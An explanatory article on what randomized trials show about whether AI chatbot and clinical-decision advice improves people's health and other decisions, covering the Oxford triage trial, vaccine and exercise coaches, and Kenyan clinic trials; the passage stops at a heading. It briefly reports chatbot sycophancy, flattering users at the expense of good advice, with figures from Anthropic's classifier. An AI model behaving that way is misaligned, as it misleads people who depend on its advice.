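# What randomized trials show about whether AI advice improves people's decisions

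## What would show that AI advice improved a decision?

AI advice is a recommendation or explanation that an AI system gives to a person, who makes the final decision. Much of it now comes from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and produce written answers. In a randomized trial of AI advice, researchers randomly assign who gets the advice, then compare what people with and without it decided, learned or experienced. Researchers have run such trials in medicine, mental health, personal life, finance, education and law. But most evidence on the quality of AI advice comes from tests of a model with no person involved, or from surveys of whether users liked the answer.

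OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. A quarter used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. The 15% figure is probably the most relevant here because it covers people facing a choice, while most of the other figures cover people looking something up.

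People also ask AI for advice on subjects other than health. Kemp's report on a Gallup survey, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, found that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool, or about one in seven of all US adults. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

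None of these figures measures whether the advice helped. Anthropic points out that a transcript cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked otherwise.

### Six levels of success

A person with a severe headache might ask a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot might recommend going to an emergency department. Most such headaches are migraines or something else that will pass, but a few come from bleeding around the brain, where a delay of hours can affect the outcome. Researchers could look for success at any of six levels.

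| Level | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The person rates the answer as clear and helpful |
| Stated intention | The person tells the researchers that they plan to go |
| Advice followed | The person goes |
| Decision correct on a vignette | The person reads a written case of a severe headache and picks the response that doctors have agreed is right |
| Real-world outcome | Doctors find the bleed in time, or the migraine passes without needless tests |
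| Lasting welfare | Months later the person is in better health, without new debts or fears, and knows what to do about the next headache |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, and chatbots do well on it. Pew Research Center found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. But someone with a headache gives that rating before knowing what is causing it. The rating can reflect how clear and kind the answer was, and how close it was to what the person hoped to hear. A chatbot that recommends a painkiller and sleep might well score higher than one that recommends going to the emergency room. It would also keep its good score in the large majority of cases, where nothing was seriously wrong.

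Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice, makes the problem worse. An automatic classifier that Anthropic ran over its sample found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. (Developers also use people's preferences between answers to train models, so the weakness of ratings matters for more than evaluation.)

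A stated intention is a little closer to action, but ordinary things often stop people from following through. The pain eases, nobody can watch the children, or they remember the last hospital bill.

Chatbots appear to have real influence on what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, so people do not follow such advice entirely blindly. But following advice helps only when the advice is good. If a chatbot wrongly told a patient with a bleed to stay at home and the patient complied, a study that counted compliance would score the missed bleed as a success. The useful measure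 is appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, and measuring it requires knowing which advice was correct.

A vignette study can check whether a decision is correct, because the case has an agreed answer, but it is less realistic. The writer has already selected the facts that matter, such as that the pain peaked within a minute, which a real patient may never think to mention. The reader is also not in pain and will not pay for the ambulance. A compliance study captures real behaviour but does not check whether it was correct. The six levels therefore do not form a strict ranking, because each of these studies measures something the other misses.

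Whether a correct decision leads to a good outcome depends partly on luck. Most people who ignore a severe headache wake up fine, and some who reach hospital promptly die anyway. If one severe headache in a hundred came from a bleed, a trial with 1,000 such patients would include about ten bleeds, far too few to show whether the advice saved anyone. So researchers have good reason to settle for vignettes. In trials with doctors, they often settle instead for a measure of how someone made or recorded a decision (a process measure), such as the quality of the doctor's notes.

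Effects on lasting welfare are the hardest to show. An emergency visit that found nothing wrong may leave the person in debt. The person may also have learned which warning signs to look for next time, or started consulting a chatbot about every minor symptom. Researchers who stop collecting data after a day or a week will miss these effects.

### How a trial isolates the effect of the advice

Comparing people who ask chatbots with people who do not would be much easier, but it can mislead because the two groups already differ. Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. Dangerous headaches are more common in older people, so chatbot users would look healthier even if the advice had no effect. With money, the bias could run the other way. Kemp reports that among Americans who sought financial guidance, 21% of the financially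 stressed used AI, against 15% of the financially fulfilled, so a naive comparison of their bank balances would make AI advice look harmful.

**Random assignment** deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the AI advice. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people with severe headaches, 200 of them over 65, and draw lots to send 500 to a chatbot. About 100 of the over-65s will be in each group. Anxious, well-insured and medically knowledgeable people will also be split about evenly, as will people with traits that nobody thought to measure.

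The other 500 form the **control group**, which shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 60% of the chatbot group reach the right level of care within a day, and 55% of the control group do. The best estimate is that the chatbot raised that share by 5 percentage points.

Suppose 200 of the 500 people offered the chatbot never open it, a few of them because their pain is so bad that they call an ambulance at once. The **intention-to-treat effect** is the difference between the groups as they were randomly assigned, with those 200 included. Dropping them would remove some of the people most certain to get care, and the groups would no longer be alike. The 5-point difference is therefore the effect of offering the chatbot. Estimating its effect on the people who follow the advice requires further assumptions.

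A **confidence interval** is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 500 people in each group, the 95% interval around those 5 points runs from about −1 to +11, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slight harm to considerable benefit. Over many repeated trials, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. A poll's margin of error describes the same kind of range. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of 1.8 points for its June survey, so its estimate that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one health reason is compatible with a true share of roughly 32% to 36%.

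Because the headache trial's interval includes zero, researchers would report a null result, or "no statistically significant difference". This does not show that the chatbot did not work, though readers often take it that way. If 5,000 people in each group had produced the same 60% and 55%, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points, and the benefit would be fairly clear. If the large trial had instead produced 55.2% and 55.0%, the interval would run from about −2 to +2 points, which would be good evidence that the chatbot makes little difference either way. Researchers would report a null result for both this trial and the small one, and readers could tell only from the width of the interval that the small trial had too little data while the large one found next to no effect. To avoid collecting too little data, careful researchers work out beforehand how many participants they need.

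Trials also use different scales, and a **standardized effect size** lets readers compare their results. It divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If average pain a week later is 3.0 out of 10 in the chatbot group and 3.5 in the control group, and the standard deviation is 2, the effect size is 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group would have less pain than about 60% of the control group. The standardized figure can obscure whether a half-point reduction in pain is worthwhile, which readers have to judge separately.

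Sometimes researchers cannot sensibly randomize individuals. A doctor who reads an AI system's advice about one patient's headache will remember it when the next patient comes in, so the control patients would get some of the advice too. A **cluster-randomized trial** randomly assigns whole groups instead, for instance 10 doctors with the AI and 10 without it, each with 50 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. If 5% of the variation in results lies between doctors, those 1,000 patients provide only as much information as about 290 unrelated ones.

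### Compared with what?

People often mix up three comparisons that can lead to very different conclusions about the same chatbot. In a hypothetical set of headache vignettes, the chatbot alone picks the right action in 90% of them. People pick the right action in 50% with no help, 60% with the chatbot, and 58% with a search engine.

The gap between the AI alone and people alone is 40 points, which measures what the model can do when given a complete, well-written case. Much of the published evidence on health chatbots also leaves out the user. OpenAI works with physicians who write realistic scenarios and detailed rubrics for a good response, and it reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on one such test, HealthBench Professional. These scores are useful for choosing between models, but the tests don't require a patient to describe a symptom, understand the reply or act on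 it.

In the invented example, people with the AI did 10 points better than people without it. The other 30 points were lost when people used the AI. They may have left out the key fact, misread the answer or not believed it.

Setting people with the AI against people with another source of help gives 2 points.

To test whether AI advice improves people's decisions, a trial has to compare people who have the AI with people who have no help or a different kind of help. Comparing the AI's own performance with that of unaided people cannot answer the question. The right control group depends on what people would otherwise have done. Kemp found that 73% of Americans who sought financial guidance did their own internet research, 35% asked family and 32% consulted a professional adviser, so a control group with no help at all would overstate the chatbot's benefit. But KFF reports that 19% of people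 who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. Some of them may have had no other source of help, and for them a comparison with no help is fair.

Researchers use several kinds of control group. An active control group gets something comparable, such as a search engine, a workbook or a chat on another topic. A waitlist control group gets nothing during the trial but is promised the treatment afterwards. Making people wait would be unethical for a possible bleed but is common for milder, lasting complaints. The choice of control also changes the meaning of a null result. If chatbot users do no better than people on a waitlist, and the confidence interval is narrow, the chatbot helped very little. If they do no better than people using a search engine, both tools may have helped a good deal.

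## Do people make better health decisions with a chatbot?

A University of Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have used. In it, 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves in a medical scenario and decided what to do. They took part online between 21 August and 14 October 2024, in single sessions with no follow-up.

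Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones and a bleed around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that influenced their choice.

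The researchers randomly assigned participants to do this with GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, Command R+ from Cohere, or no chatbot. They told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant answered for at most two scenarios, and the researchers stopped at 600 answers per group.

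The chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care. About 43% of answers were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and none of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Each group gave 600 answers, so the margin of error on each comparison is about 6 percentage points. A small benefit or harm is possible, but a large one is unlikely. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

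Chatbot users did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports this for understanding what might be wrong, but it found no clear difference in deciding where to go for care.

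### Where the right answers got lost

The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario and asked them the same questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
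| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

GPT-4o's rate of naming a relevant condition fell 29 points, from 94.7% to 65.7%, when a participant described the problem. Users of each of the three models named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, so the rate fell at least another 31 points between the chat and the final answer. This second drop is harder to explain because the right answer had already appeared on the participant's screen.

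The researchers read 30 transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants given the brain-bleed scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and light that hurt their eyes. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces part of one exchange, in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant was correctly told to seek emergency care. That participant had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the detail that points to a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the pair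 as an extreme case of inconsistency, but GPT-4o may have been responding to that difference. It still should have asked the first participant about the onset, especially since a bad headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Part of the drop occurs because a shorter list is less likely to include a correct condition, but a list of two or three conditions is also of little use to someone who can't tell which one fits.

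The models were also less accurate about the level of care. On its own, Llama 3 identified the right level 48.8% of the time, so someone who followed its advice perfectly would still have been wrong about half the time.

Users of GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing care and named fewer relevant conditions. Measuring only satisfaction would therefore have made the chatbot look successful.

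### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. The Oxford researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

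Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated participants could replace human ones, as some researchers hope, since they are cheaper and faster to use. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge who consulted one of the three chatbots. Over 300 simulated conversations, these patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved far more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Their scores on level of care were only weakly related to the human scores, and their scores on conditions were not related at all. One plausible reason for these differences is that an LLM playing a patient still picks out the symptoms that matter, which many real participants failed to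 do.

### How far the Oxford result carries

All three models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests and describe their results as a lower bound, but they doubt that the gains will necessarily reach users. The breakdown by step suggests that more medical knowledge would add little to identifying conditions, since GPT-4o alone already named a relevant one in 94.7% of cases. A better model could help a lot by asking better questions and giving a clearer final recommendation. It could also help a lot by judging urgency better, since GPT-4o alone picked the wrong level of care about a third of the time.

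Another objection is that the trial used vignettes. Participants earned £2.25 whatever they chose, so real patients might try harder and ask more follow-up questions. But real patients would not have the relevant facts written out for them. The trial may therefore have understated or overstated a chatbot's benefit, and its data don't show which.

The control group also had good alternatives to a chatbot, since its members could search the web in a country whose health service runs a detailed public website. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether people should switch from web search to a chatbot, but it doesn't estimate how a chatbot affects people who would otherwise have no help. Search has also changed since the researchers collected their data, when search engines made limited use of AI-written summaries. Anyone repeating the trial now would struggle to keep AI out of the control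 group.

Researchers in China ran a larger trial with newer models and 6,360 participants from 27 April to 1 July 2025. Its registry entry is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry data, each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the diagnosis and the right level of care, then revised both answers after using either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or an ordinary search engine. The researchers do not appear to have published any results.

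The design has two weaknesses that would matter if results appear. The researchers submitted the registration in November 2025, more than four months after they finished collecting data, so it cannot show that they chose their outcomes in advance. They also excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but set the cut-off at 360 seconds for the DeepSeek group and 180 seconds for the search group. Someone who finished in four minutes would therefore be excluded from the DeepSeek group but kept in the search group. Using DeepSeek may well take longer, but this rule could remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better than it is.

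### Tests of newer models without users

Much of the newer evidence comes from tests in which researchers put written cases directly to a model. In *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, 16 ChatGPT models each classified 45 cases ten times as needing emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, though reasoning models were better at recognising when people could look after themselves.

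In January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that they ran 60 cases under 16 variations each and compared the replies with the levels of urgency that three physicians had independently assigned. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies.

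*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that this figure depended heavily on how Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the question. The original prompts required a choice of A, B, C or D and told the model to answer even if it would normally ask for more information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models on an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

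Across all 17 of their cases the difference was much smaller. The models recommended the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free answers. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the original study's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The researchers also used LLMs to write the cases and grade the free-text answers, and they could not get access to ChatGPT Health. Given these results, it is hard to treat the 51.6% as a stable error rate, but they do not show that the product is safe.

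These tests add to the Oxford trial by showing that fairly recent models make many mistakes about urgency even when no user is involved, so better communication alone would not fix the advice. But the tests only update the figures in the "alone" columns of the table above, and they cannot show whether users of these models would choose care any better.

### Assistants that ask for missing information

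If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could ask about them, as a doctor would. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Wayfinding AI at Google to do this, developing it from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the two. In their study, 130 US adults with health questions of their own used both assistants in random order, for at least three minutes each.

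Clarifying questions appeared in 88% of the Wayfinding AI's first replies and 8% of the ordinary model's. People often answered them, and conversations about the cause of symptoms lasted about five turns with the Wayfinding AI, compared with just over three with the ordinary model. Participants rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they showed no clear preference when asked which assistant they would choose for a future topic.

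Smaller interview studies from February to June 2025 suggest that how the assistant asks questions matters a lot. In one, 8 of 10 participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before giving any answer. In another, the assistant mixed questions into its answers, and only one of 10 participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The final design put questions and answers in separate columns, so the study with 130 people cannot separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the layout.

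This research addresses the first failure in the Oxford trial, in which the model did not receive the information it needed. It did not measure whether participants made better decisions. The researchers told participants not to treat the information as advice or act on it, and they collected ratings and conversation records but did not follow up later. They also cite earlier work in which instructing models to ask clarifying questions made performance worse. A next step would be to give the Oxford scenarios to people with each kind of assistant and compare their choices of care.

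### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The Oxford participants only had to make a choice on a screen, but getting a child vaccinated, eating differently or exercising more takes action over days or months. Three trials measured both what people thought or felt and what they did. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studied parents of children who had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or whose vaccination status was unknown. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a diet coach, and *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an exercise coach.

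| Trial | Model | Participants and dates | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and UK, from March 2025 | No message, or government health materials | 45 days |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 81 people who completed the trial, May to June 2024 | A rule-based chatbot without an LLM | End of seven weeks |
| Jörke and colleagues | A coach based on an earlier GPT-4 system | 54 Apple Watch owners, May to June 2025 | The same app without LLM features | End of four weeks |

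The HPV trial, led from the University of Pennsylvania, tested persuasion more than open-ended advice, because the researchers prompted the chatbots to encourage vaccination. Parents used a chatbot for three minutes, read government materials for at least three minutes, or got no message. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with no message, the written materials raised this rating by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.70). A chatbot with GPT-4o's default style raised it by 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65), and one with shorter, more conversational replies raised it by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49).

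ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that, at 15 days, parents who had used the conversational chatbot still had stronger reported intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV than parents who got no message. By 45 days, only parents who had read the written materials did. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message.

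The senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with the no-message group and stopped after the first session, they would have reported a clear success for the chatbot. But the comparison with written materials may have slightly favored the materials. The first author, Neil Sehgal, points out that hesitant parents might not spend a full three minutes on a government webpage unless asked.

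An earlier trial in China had a more encouraging result. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, assigned groups of parents of middle-school girls to get a vaccine chatbot or not. Penn Engineering reports that two weeks of access made parents more likely to vaccinate their daughters or book an appointment, compared with no intervention. The weaker control group in China cannot fully explain the different results, because the Penn chatbots did not increase vaccinations even compared with no message. The longer access probably mattered, and counting a booked appointment as a success might have too. The Chinese trial is the best evidence here that a chatbot can change what people do about their health, though it does not show whether a good leaflet would have done the same.

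The diet trial found little effect on mood or behaviour. All participants kept a food diary and used a chatbot that summarised it with fixed rules. Llama 3 also reworded the messages for one group, and for another it both reworded them and offered counselling on problems such as stress eating. In an earlier test with 20 people, about 65% of responses had favoured the reworded messages. Over seven weeks, the trial found no significant effect on positive or negative mood. The only significant difference in diet was in how closely people met their carbohydrate targets. Li and colleagues had made 18 such comparisons and would expect about one false positive by chance, so they did not treat this difference as evidence of a benefit.

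This trial may be a poor guide to what current chatbots could do. The model was small, its counselling did not draw on the user's food diary, and some participants found the advice generic or even counterproductive. The trial could also have missed a moderate benefit because each group had fewer than 30 people. Still, it shows that people can prefer a chatbot's wording without eating better.

The exercise trial comes closest to separating a change in mindset from a change in behaviour, because participants' watches recorded their activity. Both groups had an app called Bloom with weekly plans, reminders and a virtual garden that grew as they exercised. One group also had an LLM coach that discussed their goals and adjusted their plans. On a five-point scale, participants' belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without it. Their satisfaction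 with their activity levels rose by 1.4 points with the coach and 1.0 without it. Jörke and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, because they had collected many survey measures without firm predictions, so the results are suggestive at best.

The watch data showed no advantage for the coach. The share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% without it. Average activity was slightly higher in the control group, although it held up slightly better from week to week in the coached group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have needed hundreds of participants to detect a small effect. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app. In interviews, many praised the coach's gentleness, but one complained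 that it kept offering to let them do less.

Jörke and colleagues suggest that people's attitude to exercise improves first, which helps them keep exercising later. This is plausible, but a four-week trial is too short to test it. In the HPV trial, the chatbots' effect on intentions had disappeared by day 45, and vaccinations had not increased by then.

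## Do patients fare better when clinicians get AI advice?

Many people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms that the chatbot needed, and then could not tell which of its suggestions was right. Clinicians know what to ask and can often recognise a bad suggestion, so AI advice might help patients more when it goes to a clinician. The best test of this so far is a Kenyan trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

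### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the patient's record. It then shows a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor problem or red for a critical concern, with advice on what to do. Officers get the advice without asking for it and can ignore it.

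The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult switched on (52) or off (51). The control group used the same record system and any other sources they normally relied on. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit, and neither the callers nor the patients knew which group the officer was in.

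The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family doctors independently judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were about 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

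Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. This is fair in absolute terms, because only about 2% of patients had a failure that the AI could have prevented. But the size of any relative benefit remains uncertain. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and a co-author, Bilal Mateen, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Even fewer patients were admitted to hospital or died, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

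### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

The raw failure rate is slightly lower in the control group, but the adjusted estimate favours the AI, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw control officers and 90 saw officers with AI. At Zimmerman, the largest site, 401 saw control officers and 1,088 saw officers with AI. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or quicker to come back, the group with more of its patients there will have more failures whether or not the AI helps.

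An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The AI prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids it by giving most weight to comparisons between officers in the same clinic. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others for reasons unrelated to the AI.

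This explanation is an inference from the patient numbers, but it fits the results by clinic, which favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, and the researchers made this adjustment in their main analysis. But they had only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers, or about two per officer, so 0.77 is a rough estimate. Missing data add some doubt, because the missing cases are few relative to the 9,691 patients but not relative to the 196 failures. The researchers could not reach 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, and they excluded another 254 visits because it was unclear whether the patient had been exposed to the right condition. They still call the analysis intention-to-treat, which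 strictly would include those visits.

### Better notes

The trial had clearer results for process measures. Doctors on the expert panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note may partly reflect what GPT-4o wrote, and the officer may not have examined or treated the patient any differently.

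Officers' prescribing did not clearly change. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.55, which is too wide to rule out a substantial change either way. There was also no clear difference in how officers diagnosed or treated high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, more than the 4 cents the AI cost, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, which is unsurprising since they never saw the tool.

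Officers often followed only part of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases, which left 716 unjustified responses. Even if these included all 232 cases in which officers ignored the advice, at least 484 came from officers who had followed some of it, so getting officers to look at the alerts would evidently not have been enough.

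### Fewer errors on paper

An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reported more encouraging results. It examined 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to get AI Consult, again with GPT-4o, while the other half worked without it. The study is sometimes mistakenly described as non-randomized because Penda ran it as a quality-improvement project. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

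A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had data for fewer than 40% of patients.

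Fewer clinician errors might not make patients feel better because most patients get better anyway. The study's figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of the control group's visits, yet few of the patients who answered the phone still felt unwell. Someone with a cold who gets a needless antibiotic will usually recover within eight days, and so will someone whose clinician forgot to write down the follow-up plan, which the panel could also count against the treatment.

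Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. By the end of the study, notes had a median length of about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the control group. The panel could judge only what clinicians had written down, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the records, and both models' ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the doctors' ratings did. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians who write for an LLM may learn to write what an LLM rates highly. The doctors agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors.

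Good care can make some outcomes look worse. Patients were less likely to seek further care outside Penda when a doctor had judged their medication inappropriate (7.9%) than when all of it was appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they got the medicine they needed. A patient who is correctly refused antibiotics may therefore be dissatisfied and go to another clinic. In the later trial, a patient who came back with the same cough could count as a treatment failure.

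Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. In the NPR story on Michigan Public's site, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have only a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and a researcher phoning on day 14 might have recorded a success. A short trial can miss a benefit like this, though one story can't show how often that happens.

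The two Kenyan studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. In the first month of the earlier study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then began giving clinicians individual feedback on unresolved red alerts and had respected colleagues coach them. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice because they wanted to test the tool under routine conditions.

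The timing may also have weakened the later trial's comparison. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the new control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts in the first place, and the share of visits that triggered one fell from 45% to 35%. If officers kept those habits after losing access, the trial measured the effect of continued advice but missed some of what they had already learned from the tool.

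### Doctors working through written cases

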